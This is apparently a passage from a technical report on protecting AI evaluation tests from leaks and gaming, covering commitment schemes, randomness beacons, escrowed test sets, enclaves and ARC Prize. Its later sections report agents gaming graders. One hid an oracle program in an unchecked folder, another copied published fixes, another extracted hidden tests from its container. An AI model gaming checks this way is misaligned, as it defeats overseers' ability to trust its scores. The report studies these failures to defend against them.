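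### Combining a secret with a beacon value

The robot check can use both kinds of randomness. The validator commits to a secret s before the freeze, a beacon publishes a value R after it, and the validator computes

test seed = HMAC(s, R).

The validator then derives the 100 episode seeds from this seed instead of the master seed. The procedure changes on only three days of the week. On Monday the validator commits to s and also names an exact beacon round, such as the first drand round after noon on Wednesday. On Wednesday the validator waits for the beacon to publish R before computing the seed and running the test. On Friday the auditor also checks the beacon's signature and recomputes the seed from s and R.

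The secret restrains the developer, and the beacon value restrains the validator.

| Source of the seed | What the validator could do | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| s alone | Grind before committing, or leak the test before the freeze | Train on a leaked test |
| R alone | Nothing, if the rule fixes the round and the generator | Compute the test as soon as R appears, and train the next version on it |
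| HMAC(s, R) | Leak s, which is useless until R appears | Nothing until s is public or the validator leaks it |

A beacon alone cannot hide a test from an agent that is still training, because everyone can read R within seconds. The developer could generate all 100 episodes and add them to the training data. Even a frozen agent could look up R during the test and run the public generator, if it can run code and use the internet. R alone would be enough for a controller that only moves legs and will never change again.

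The combination also helps against a validator and developer who collude. Both may know s on Monday, but neither knows R until after the freeze, so they can't train the controller on the test or pick an easy one. Once R appears, though, they can share s and train the next version on the same episodes. If the validator intends to reuse those episodes, outsiders still have to trust it to keep s secret.

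The validator must commit to s before R exists, or it could try different values of s with the known R and keep the one it prefers. It must also name the exact drand round. If it promised only to use "a later drand value", it could wait for one it liked, and with three-second rounds it would have 60 to choose from after three minutes. Brandão (2021) makes the general point in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that publicly auditable randomness must be accompanied by a precisely specified deterministic process.

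A validator who wants to keep one secret for many weeks can sign R instead of computing an HMAC. Checking an HMAC requires knowing s, but anyone can check a signature with the validator's public key while the private key stays secret. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe this method for online games in *Building Random, Fair, and Verifiable Games on Blockchain*. The host signs an input with a scheme that allows only one valid signature per input, then hashes the signature.

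### NoCherry, a protocol for choosing what to reveal

A beacon's output can also determine which parts of a secret record the validator must open. In the Merkle-tree example, the auditor chose 20 of the 100 episodes, so everyone else had to trust the auditor's choice. Karamuk and colleagues' proposed protocol, NoCherry, uses drand to select the parts instead. The secret record might contain private test questions or data from robot episodes.

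1. The data holder hashes each item together with its own 32-byte salt.
2. The holder signs the list of hashes, along with a name for the audit, the share of items that it will reveal, and the number of the current drand round. That number is the anchor, a.
3. The holder sends the signed list to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server records the arrival time, and refuses the list if round a + 2 is due within a second.
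4. When round a + 2 appears, each server computes which items the holder must reveal from the beacon value and the hash of the signed list. It then signs a receipt.
5. The holder publishes the selected items and their salts.
6. An auditor repeats the calculation and checks every signature and hash. This works offline, so the evidence remains usable even if the servers shut down.

The anchor lets the servers agree on a round without communicating. If each server used the next round after it received the list, the servers could draw different samples from a list sent close to the start of a round. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers and artificial delays of up to three seconds. Without an anchor, the servers disagreed about the round in 211 of 420 trials, and in 208 of those they also selected different items.

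The 630 trials with an anchor produced 1,890 submissions. The servers accepted 807, all of which used round a + 2. The acceptance rate was low partly because 420 of the trials deliberately submitted the list one to six seconds late. When the holder submitted promptly and used its own clock to help set the anchor, the servers accepted 97% of submissions, and 126 of 140 trials succeeded at all three servers. The servers ran on a local testbed with the live drand beacon, so the trials did not measure long-distance delays or clocks that drift apart.

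How likely is the sample to contain a bad item? If k of n items are bad and the holder must reveal m, the probability is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the probability that all m items come from the good ones. With 1,000 items, of which 10 are bad and 100 come up for inspection, P is about 0.65. The holder escapes with probability 0.35. Fifty bad items would almost certainly produce at least one in the sample, but a single bad item has a 90% chance of staying hidden.

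Grinding undermines these figures. The holder can create five lists of the same data by changing the salts, register all five, and show the auditor only the most favourable receipt. The holder gets caught only if all five samples contain a bad item, so the probability of escape rises to

1 − 0.653^5 ≈ 0.88.

This also makes deterrence much harder. If the sample has a 10% chance of containing the only bad item, a penalty of nine times the gain from cheating is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. With five hidden attempts, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

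NoCherry's name rule limits the holder to one attempt. The auditor fixes the audit's name and a set of servers in advance, and requires a receipt from every server. An honest server accepts only one list under each name. If at least one server is honest, the holder can collect all the receipts for at most one list, even if the other servers help the holder cheat.

The holder might still see a bad selection, claim that a server failed and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor queries the servers directly after the selection round for the list stored under the agreed name. If there is one, the audit uses that list, whatever the holder says. The drawback is that an honest holder can fail the audit because of a genuine failure at one server.

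The robot's developer could cheat in a similar way by publishing the hashes of 60 slightly different controllers on Tuesday and later presenting the one that passed. To prevent this, the reward check needs its own rule allowing only one frozen controller per named test.

Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge several limits of NoCherry. Anyone can create new signing keys for free, so someone has to tie each key to a real institution, or the holder can get extra attempts under other identities. If all the required servers collude, they can backdate a list. The protocol also covers only the items on the list, so a holder who removed the bad ones before hashing would pass. The current version has not yet run in production.

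### When someone refuses to reveal

On Wednesday, the validator is the first to learn how often the robot fell. If it dislikes the result, it can claim to have lost the secret s. If everyone then agrees to start again with a new secret, the validator can grind through seeds one at a time, making an excuse for each one it rejects. A robot that passes on 5% of seeds has a 9.75% chance of passing in at least one of two attempts.

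The same problem affects public randomness made by commit and reveal. In an example from Mell and colleagues, Alice and Bob each commit to a random number, then reveal and combine them. Alice can wait for Bob to reveal his number, compute the result, and "hit the reset button" by pretending that her system crashed. If she wants a particular bit to be 1 and can force one restart, her chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Cryptographers call this last-revealer bias. A threshold beacon avoids it because any sufficiently large group of operators can finish the signature without the others.

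In 1981, Blum anticipated that a party might walk away after seeing an unwelcome result. In his protocol, both parties sign their messages, and a judge forces the protocol to completion if one of them quits. Other designs make the party post a bond, which it loses if it doesn't reveal its secret. This works only while the bond is worth more than the result. Mell and colleagues suggest using a hash chain and storing a copy of its last value elsewhere, so the party can't credibly claim that a crash destroyed the secret.

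NoCherry counts a selected item as failed if it has no opening. This is fair when the party withholding the opening is the one being audited. In the robot check, though, a hostile validator could withhold s to make a good controller fail. A missing reveal there should void the check and count against the validator, not the developer.

Timelock encryption can make the refusal pointless. An older form, the time-lock puzzle, hides a value behind a long calculation that extra processors cannot speed up. If Alice publishes her number inside a one-hour puzzle and everyone reveals five minutes later, her refusal delays the result by an hour at most. A newer scheme, tlock, encrypts a message so that drand's signature for a chosen future round is the key that opens it. This requires a drand network that signs only the round number, because the sender has to know in advance what the operators will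 sign.

On Monday, the validator could publish a copy of s encrypted to Thursday's drand round, next to the commitment. Anyone could then decrypt it on Thursday without the validator's help. However, a dishonest validator could encrypt the wrong value, and nobody would discover this until the decrypted value failed to match the commitment. If R also comes from drand, a large enough group of colluding operators could work out both s and R before the freeze. Taking R from another source, such as public dice, would avoid relying on the same operators for both values.

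### Test sets drawn in public

If the developer has finished changing the agent, the test doesn't have to stay secret after the draw. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) propose a public test set. The parties first fix the model, the test generator, the scoring rules and the method for turning a public number into seeds. They then wait for a lottery draw or a beacon value to supply that number. A lottery is a good source because anyone able to rig it would usually profit more from rigging it for another purpose.

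Everyone can now generate the same test cases. The model's owner runs the model on all of them once and makes claims about the results, and any number of auditors can check those claims with little computation. Suppose the owner publishes the outcomes of 10,000 robot episodes and understates the fall rate by two percentage points. At least 200 of the published outcomes must be false. An auditor who then reruns 150 randomly chosen episodes has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false outcome.

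The savings grow as the audit becomes more precise. Halving the tolerated error makes the test set about four times as large but only doubles the number of cases each auditor has to check. If the data come from the real world, the auditor still has to collect the full number of fresh examples, even though it needs to evaluate only a few.

The certificate covers the generated cases, which may differ from reality. Couteau and colleagues measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the simulated and real probabilities of any event. If the distance between simulated and real ground is 0.01, the overall fall rate can differ by at most one percentage point. The limit is much looser for rare conditions. If 5% of simulated episodes take place on ice, the formula allows the fall rate on ice to differ by as much as 50 points.

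The next version of the agent needs a fresh public set. This is easy to produce for the robot, because another lottery draw generates another 10,000 episodes, but questions that experts have to write by hand are much harder to replace.

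## Private test sets held by a third party

A seed can replace a stored test only if a program can generate the test. This works for the robot's episodes, since a 32-byte seed recreates all of them and a new seed produces a fresh set with almost no effort. Other tests need people to invent a puzzle unlike any earlier one, write a prompt designed to get a model to help with a chemical weapon, or judge whether the model's reply was harmful. A seed can't regenerate these cases, so the validator has to store and guard them.

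Replacing such a set is expensive. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes testing candidate puzzles on 407 people in 515 sessions to make sure that ordinary people could solve them. At $115 to $150 a session, the base pay alone came to at least $59,000, and many of the puzzles tested never entered the final set.

Researchers can also spoil a test set accidentally. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that published studies had leaked 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to closed models. The leaks occurred when researchers sent test questions through interfaces whose terms did not rule out reuse by the provider.

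In escrow, a party other than the agent's developer holds the test set. This custodian may be the validator or a separate organisation that both the validator and the developer trust.

### From writing to publication

For example, a safety institute might keep 1,000 questions in escrow for several years.

1. Write. Experts write the questions, answers and marking rules under confidentiality agreements, and other experts check them.
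2. Commit. The institute hashes each item with its own salt, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and publishes the root, so that it can later open some items without the rest.
3. Store. The institute keeps the items and salts offline, with a backup, because nobody can open an item whose salt is lost.
4. Use. The institute tests frozen agents and publishes each score next to the root.
5. Open a sample. An auditor reads some of the items and checks them against the root. A randomness beacon can choose which ones, as in NoCherry.
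6. Retire. The institute stops using the set once too many people have seen the items, too many scores have come out, or the best agents answer nearly everything.
7. Publish. The institute releases all the items and salts. Anyone can then rebuild the root and read the questions behind the old scores.

Hand-written test sets contain mistakes, and correcting an item changes its hash. Chollet and colleagues found and fixed small errors in a handful of their puzzles' example grids. To distinguish an honest correction from tampering, a custodian who had already committed to a set could publish a new root and a list of the changed positions, then open both versions of those items when the set is retired.

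Rajore and colleagues point out that the owner of a test could reveal a sample of good questions to the auditor and then test agents on a different, worse set. To prevent this, the owner has to give auditors and developers the same commitment and prove that the questions used in the test are the committed ones. How hard that proof is depends on where the test runs.

### Who sees the questions and who sees the model

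The developer usually wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) secret, and the owner of the test wants to keep the questions secret. Running the test requires both, so some person or system has to bring them together. TRUCE, a platform from Microsoft Research India, supports the first five arrangements below. Rajore and colleagues measured the times for one sample on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

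| Arrangement | Who could read the questions | Who could read the weights | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test through the developer's interface | Test owner and developer | Developer | not measured |
| Test owner runs a public model | Test owner | Everyone | not measured |
| Trusted organisation runs the test | Test owner and the organisation | Developer and the organisation | 0.053 s |
| Secure enclave | Test owner, if the enclave is sound | Developer, if the enclave is sound | 0.054 s |
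| Multi-party computation | Test owner | Developer | 12.3 s |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | not measured |

Most people test commercial models through the developer's interface, which reveals the questions to the developer, who should not see them. A trusted organisation that holds both the questions and the model avoids this without extra computation, but its staff could copy both. Developers rarely accept that risk for their best models. The other three arrangements rely partly on hardware or mathematics instead of trust in people.

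### A double-blind test of Gemini

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a chip that encrypts its own memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When the enclave starts, it hashes every layer of its software and signs the hashes, producing a report called an attestation.

The test owner sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the report, so that an old report can't be reused. The owner releases the questions only if the hashes in the report match the expected ones. The owner also has to know which program each hash stands for. With reproducible builds, anyone can compile the public source code and get exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash.

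In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, which had one Nvidia H100 processor and ran in Google's own cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and judged them. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

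Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini. They put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article. Rajore and colleagues measured about 1% for Llama 2, but 18% for BERT, a much smaller model. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

Reviewing code may expose trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The pilot did not achieve this because Google's software for running Gemini used proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace. AVERI therefore could not inspect everything, but it accepted the arrangement.

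Another weakness of the pilot was that AVERI had to trust Google more than the general scheme requires. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, the party that should not see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds. Running the enclave in another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would remove much of the need for that trust.

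An enclave can also show that the questions used for scoring are the ones that were audited. The custodian sends it the questions with their salts, and the enclave recomputes the root and reports it with the score. Rajore and colleagues note that this needs no further proof, because the attestation already covers the program that does the checking.

### Computing on hidden data

Multi-party computation lets two parties compute a result together while each keeps its own data secret. A simple version splits every number into random-looking shares. Suppose all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The test owner splits 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107 and so give 7. The developer splits 5 into 88 and 17, which add up to 105 and so give 5. One computer receives 61 and 88, and the other receives 46 and 17. Neither pair reveals anything about 7 or 5. To add the hidden numbers, each computer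 adds its two shares. The first gets 49 and the second gets 63, and these add up to 112, which gives 12.

The two computers can add numbers without communicating until the end, but they must communicate to multiply them, because each share of one number has to be multiplied by both shares of the other. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every word, so the computers must exchange a lot of data. With EzPC, the system that TRUCE uses, they exchanged about 39 gigabytes for each Llama 2 sample. Testing all 5,153 samples would take 17.6 hours and 199 terabytes of traffic, compared with less than five minutes on a trusted organisation's machine.

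That may be practical for an annual audit of a small model, but not for frequent checks of a large one. The fastest systems also rely on both parties running the agreed code faithfully, which is a strong assumption when the developer's product depends on the score. Both parties must also know the model's architecture, though not its weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs let outsiders check a model's score without seeing its weights, but they don't hide the test from the party that runs the model, which needs the questions to produce the proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on the test and, for each output, produces a short proof that it came from a model with that hash. A customer who later suspects that the developer has switched models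 can demand the same kind of proof for a new answer.

Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Each proof took 3.1 seconds for a small image classifier with about 20,000 weights. For a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, proving one output took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, though anyone could check the proof in under three seconds. Longer answers need a separate proof for each token (a word or piece of a word). At the language model's speed, proving a thousand one-token answers would take a single machine 32 days, and Llama 2 has 28,000 times as many weights as that model. The developer can still publish the answers immediately and supply the proofs later.

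These experiments used secret weights and public test data, but escrow needs the reverse. For a secret test, South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the questions and proving the score against it. A custodian who holds both the model and the questions could use this proof to show outsiders that the score came from the committed set. But South and colleagues warn that a score on a test nobody knows anything about is "information-free in a vacuum". For example, a developer could write 1,000 questions that its model already answers correctly, commit to them, and prove a perfect score.

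### Hashmarks: public questions with hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a scheme with no custodian. It is meant for dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where a published answer key would also serve as instructions for causing harm.

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, then hashes each answer with the question as its salt.
2. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and hash their answers in the same way.
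3. The auditor keeps the questions on which enough experts gave matching hashes, without ever seeing an answer.
4. The auditor publishes the questions and the hashes.

Anyone can now ask a model the questions, hash its answers and count the matches. The wording has to match exactly, because "ethanol" and "ethyl alcohol" have unrelated hashes. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name, or for its structure in a fixed notation.

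This scheme is weak because the salt has to be public from the start so that people can check their own answers. An attacker can use the same salt to check thousands of guesses, and needs at most two to find the answer to a yes-or-no question. Using a different question as the salt for each answer only stops the attacker from reusing one table of hashes for the whole test.

Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function. The suggested setting takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor and uses 100 megabytes of memory. If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, trying them all takes a week on one core, but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores. A language model can also shorten the search by ranking the candidates. If the right answer is among its first 100 guesses, the search takes under two hours on one core.

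Bricman replies that a model able to rank the answer so highly already has some of the knowledge. That is a fair defence of the answers' secrecy, but it does not help a reward check, because an agent with the hashes could keep guessing until it found a match, and a developer could train on the recovered answers. Developers can also lie about how many answers matched. A hashmark is therefore most useful to a developer who honestly wants to know what a model can do. Bricman did not test the hashmark on any model.

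### The ARC Prize test sets

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the longest-running public trial of keeping test sets in escrow. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet released 800 puzzles and kept 100 private.

Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles. In the 2024 competition, entrants submitted programs that ran without internet access, so the puzzles never left the organisers' system, but entrants saw their scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC Prize 2024* that the organisers had reported about 10,000 such scores by the end of 2024, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden puzzles.

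It is hard to tell how much damage this did. A second hidden set of 100 puzzles, added in mid-2024, allows a rough comparison. The program that won in 2024 scored 53.5% on the old set and 56% on the newer one, while the 2020 winner scored about 20% and 17% respectively. If the 2024 program had owed much of its score to leaked information, it should have done clearly worse on the newer set. But nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and with 100 puzzles a score near 50% typically varies by about five points through luck.

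The newer set is for testing commercial models. Their developers don't share the weights, so the testers have to send the puzzles to the developers' servers. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the competitions, therefore calls this set "semi-private" and keeps the original kind of private set for programs that run offline.

For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers prepared 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the competition used the semi-private set for scores during the contest and the private set for final scores. The 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, but the feedback they received during the contest came from puzzles that did not decide the prizes. The organisers also matched the sets to within one percentage point on average human accuracy, which makes a large gap between an entry's two scores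 a warning sign.

ARC Prize requires every provider whose model it tests to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to keep the puzzles. It also switches off web search, which could leak them, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It acknowledges that some leakage is still possible. Outsiders cannot check whether a provider deleted the data. An enclave would give better protection, but the largest models need many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues leave enclaves of that size to future work.

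ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. For community entries, it accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the two results are within three points of each other. This test is weak because, with only 120 puzzles, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by four or five points.

A private test set can lose its value without leaking. During a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the numbers in the grids by the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had learned from a lot of ARC data. The public puzzles would be enough to explain this knowledge. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those, which prepares a model for the hidden puzzles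 even if nobody has seen them.

The third version, released in March 2026, therefore makes the hidden part unlike the public part. It replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics.

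When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on its semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard test software, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. A model that had memorised the games would presumably have done well with both, so the difference suggests Astra was mostly working the games out. It also needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

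Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set in the results of 4 December, with a top score of 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. In the same results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with the special software. Both of these older versions are now close to retirement because AI systems can solve them, whether or not anything leaked.

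### Judging a test that outsiders cannot read

Critics object that outsiders cannot judge the quality of a secret test, which may contain wrong answers and ambiguous or repeated questions. Readers can find and report such faults in a public test, but with a secret one they have to rely on the custodian.

Custodians can submit to outside review. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics that reviews its methods but not each result. The foundation's written policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, yet its published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Outsiders can see this discrepancy only because ARC Prize publishes its costs, and they have no similar way to check how it handles the hidden games.

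Opening a random sample of committed items gives outsiders direct evidence of the test set's quality. As with the robot's 100 episodes, if at least 5% of a large set is faulty, the probability that 100 random items all look sound is at most about 0.6%. Rajore and colleagues give this guarantee and stress the role of the commitment. Without it, a dishonest owner could wait for the auditor to choose items and then write good questions for those positions.

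Auditing a small test set by sampling exposes a large share of it. If 6 of 120 puzzles are faulty, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one has to open 47 at random, more than a third of the set. The custodian then has to replace any opened puzzles that become public. It can keep using them if only the auditor sees them, but then everyone else has to trust the auditor.

An audit program can partly avoid this problem. Rajore and colleagues suggest running it on the whole set inside an enclave or by multi-party computation, and releasing only the result. Such a program could count duplicates or check that every question has exactly one correct option, but it could not easily check whether a question is fair.

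A commitment shows that the test set has not changed, but not that it was good or complete to begin with. Suppose the validator writes 1,200 questions, tries them on a favoured model, deletes 200 that the model got wrong, and commits to the rest. Every opened question will be sound and the root will match for years, even though the set favours that model. A set of 1,000 excellent chemistry questions presented as a test of science would pass the same checks, despite leaving out every other science.

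The validator can make such selection harder by publishing a specification before anyone writes a question. The specification might require 200 questions in each of five subjects and list the only grounds for removing one. An auditor can compare the opened sample with those quotas, and an enclave can count the questions in each subject across the full set. Readers can judge the specification from the start because it reveals no answers.

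## Running a hidden check during training

The robot's reward check takes place after the developer has stopped training. If the robot has learned to lunge instead of walk, the developer finds out only after the computing time has been used. A hidden check during training would reveal the problem sooner. But the agent is still changing then, so the results can affect it, and how much depends on how the developer uses them.

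### Reward, gate or record

Suppose the validator tests the current controller on the same 100 hidden episodes every hour.

The developer can use the result of the hidden check as all or part of the reward. Training then adjusts the controller towards behaviour that scored well, and each adjustment adds a little information about the hidden episodes to the controller's weights.

The developer can instead train on a different reward and use the hidden check only to decide which checkpoints (saved copies of the controller) to keep. The hidden score then no longer adjusts any weights, but the developer still keeps the checkpoint that happens to suit the hidden episodes. Suppose 20 checkpoints each fall in 5% of the episodes that the generator could produce, and each is tested on 100 hidden episodes. If their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that the best checkpoint falls at most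 twice, which would suggest a fall rate of 2% or lower when the true rate is 5%.

The validator can also store the results as a record that nobody acts on until training ends. Nothing about the test then reaches the agent, but the record can't be used to correct a run that is going wrong. It also easily becomes a gate. A developer who looks at it halfway through and abandons a bad run is using it to select agents, as is one who uses it to pick the best checkpoint at the end. Using the record to choose the settings for the next run passes information about the test to the next agent.

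*EdgeBench* describes a run with both visible and hidden scores. The agent had 12 hours to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the detectors' data. It submitted its work for scoring 224 times. The system also scored 23 snapshots, taken every half hour, without showing the agent the results, so the agent could not use them to guide its work. But the published account tracks the best score so far across all 247 evaluations, and reporting the best of many scores is also a form of selection.

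With a generator, the validator can easily keep rewards, checkpoint selection and the final test separate by drawing a different master seed for each.

### Fitting a test without seeing it

An agent can work out a seed by searching for it, as in the MLS-Bench probe, but if the test stays the same, the agent can adapt to it from the reward alone.

Suppose the hidden test is a single ten-second episode in which the push comes in the fourth second, and an untrained controller braces in a random second. The developer trains it by group-relative policy optimisation, a method that Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, describe as common in recent agent training. The method runs the same task several times and gives attempt i the advantage

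Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose one of eight attempts braces in the fourth second and earns a reward of 1, while the other seven fall and earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. After enough rounds, the controller always braces in the fourth second, even though it has never read the seed or the time of the push and its code contains nothing suspicious.

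If each group of eight attempts instead gets a new push time, bracing in the fourth second helps in only a tenth of the groups, and no other fixed second does better. Reacting to the push still helps across groups. The validator can still derive all the push times from a committed master seed, so an auditor can recreate them later.

During development, the judge for the walker task in *EdgeBench* used one fixed episode. One agent's walker scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others. ByteDance responded by testing on several hidden seeds. This makes fitting harder, but an agent can still fit its walker to the seeds if they stay the same.

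### Keeping the judge separate

SForge, the software that runs *EdgeBench*, starts its two containers from separate templates, called images. The work image holds the code, documentation and local tests, and the judge image holds the hidden tests and grading scripts. A server outside both containers receives each submission, checks which session it came from and queues it for judging. The background snapshots go through a separate channel that the agent cannot use.

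SForge destroys the judge container after each run because submitted code runs near the hidden tests and, in a permanent container, could leave notes for the next submission. Shao and colleagues describe a milder problem with leftover memory in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents. The task was to write one strong program for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. Each opponent played 100 rounds in a row, and the programs kept their stored data between rounds. The agent's program alternated between two ready-made strategies, counted the wins and settled on the better one. Shao and colleagues count this as a shortcut, although adapting to an opponent is arguably part of the game.

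Separate containers don't help if the grading rules have a loophole. In another *EdgeBench* task, the search for forbidden code skipped a folder named "baseline". An agent moved a program that relied on an oracle, a ready-made source of correct answers, into that folder. The program solved 82 of 84 hidden cases and scored 0.980, while the best submission that used the intended method scored 0.121. ByteDance found this during development and then extended its checks to every folder the agent could write to.

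Internet access can also let an agent copy published solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised set of 731 software tasks, reports that a leading model copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351, so about a third of the successes had depended on copying. The new version cuts off the network while the agent works and deletes the project history that contained the fixes. It also replaces an instruction not to edit the tests with a program that undoes any edits to them before grading.

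### Generating tasks from a hidden answer

A check that serves as the reward needs a large supply of tasks, because each task becomes less useful as the agent trains on it. Hu and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, built 1,170 task environments by starting from the answers. In one task, the agent must repair a shop's messy sales data.

1. A program expands a seed into a complete and correct set of customers, products and sales.
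2. It writes the data out as ordinary files and checks that it can recover the original from them.
3. It damages the files in ways that it records, for instance by duplicating some sales and deleting others.
4. The agent receives the damaged files and written instructions. The original data stay out of its reach as the answer key.

Each environment also has a sealed suite of hidden tests, mainly to guard against a faulty grader. Some tests rewrite an answer without changing its meaning and check that the grade stays the same. Others submit plausible but outdated answers, which must fail. Before accepting an environment, Hu and colleagues require that 14 known tricks, such as submitting an empty file or a copy of the input, score zero and that two independently written solvers produce identical output.

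Generating an environment takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time, or 82 seconds at the 90th percentile, and needs no language model. At the median rate, generating all 1,170 environments would take about ten hours on one processor core. Writing the generators takes more work, but coding agents do this once for each kind of task, and people then review their work.

The training reward is 1 for a complete solution, plus a quarter of a progress score that runs from 0 to 1. With only pass-or-fail rewards, an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all eight attempts in a group 66% of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). Every reward would then be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the group. The progress score gives failed attempts different rewards depending on how close they came to a solution. It also reveals more about the hidden answer with each attempt. This matters little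 if the next task comes from a new seed, but a great deal if the same task returns hundreds of times.

Results on other tests suggest that the trained models did not simply fit the generated tasks. A model with 27 billion parameters raised its success rate from 9% to 14% on 22 tasks from Terminal-Bench 3.0, and from 4% to 10% on 18 tasks from version 4.0. These sets are small, but memorised answers to the synthetic tasks would not explain the gains.

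The experiments provide less evidence about the value of hiding the answer. With pass-or-fail rewards, a smaller model averaged 0.25 on a test of computing and mathematics when its work was graded against the hidden data, and 0.24 when it was graded by a program that GPT-5.6 had written from the agent's view of the task. The untrained model also scored 0.25. Only adding partial credit raised the average, to 0.29.

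### When hidden files are within reach

Shao and colleagues looked for isolation failures with an auditing tool called HackDetect. The tool uses the saved instructions, actions, submission and score from each of the 2,385 runs. A language model judges whether the setup exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The model must cite specific records, and the tool checks that they exist.

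Among 53 science runs that people had labelled by hand, the tool found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a published solution. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions.

The most serious exposure of hidden tests occurred in a software-repair task from SWE-bench Pro, the predecessor of the revised benchmark above. The container held both the finished fix and the hidden tests. The agent extracted the tests, ran them, and confirmed that its files matched the finished version byte for byte. In several other tasks, the agent did not exploit a similar exposure.

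| Task | What the setup exposed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the software tool Ansible | The finished fix and the hidden tests | Used both |
| Train a tiny network to play Connect-3 | The correct test labels, stored in the work image | No evidence of use |
| Join two data tables quickly | The expected number of matches and a checksum | Wrote a genuine program |
| Sort 50 million numbers quickly | The same numbers in all five timed trials | Wrote a genuine program |
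| Summarise a book chapter | Full marks for an empty file | Wrote no summary and got full marks |

The Connect-3 task rewarded accuracy and small size, so a program that returned the stored labels could have achieved perfect accuracy without a network. In the last case the agent didn't exploit anything, but its score was still wrong.

The Connect-3, table-joining and sorting tasks come from AutoLab, where two thirds of the tasks had an exposure. That figure doesn't measure how often agents cheated. Most of the other benchmarks had far fewer findings, though the rates are hard to compare because five of the samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious.

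A weakness that no agent has exploited is still worth fixing, especially when the check serves as the reward. An agent that writes a legitimate sorting program today may try something else over thousands of training attempts, and training will reinforce whatever earns reward. For AutoLab, Shao and colleagues recommend creating the hidden labels inside the judge's container and using fresh inputs for every timed run.

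### Reused inputs in GPU contests

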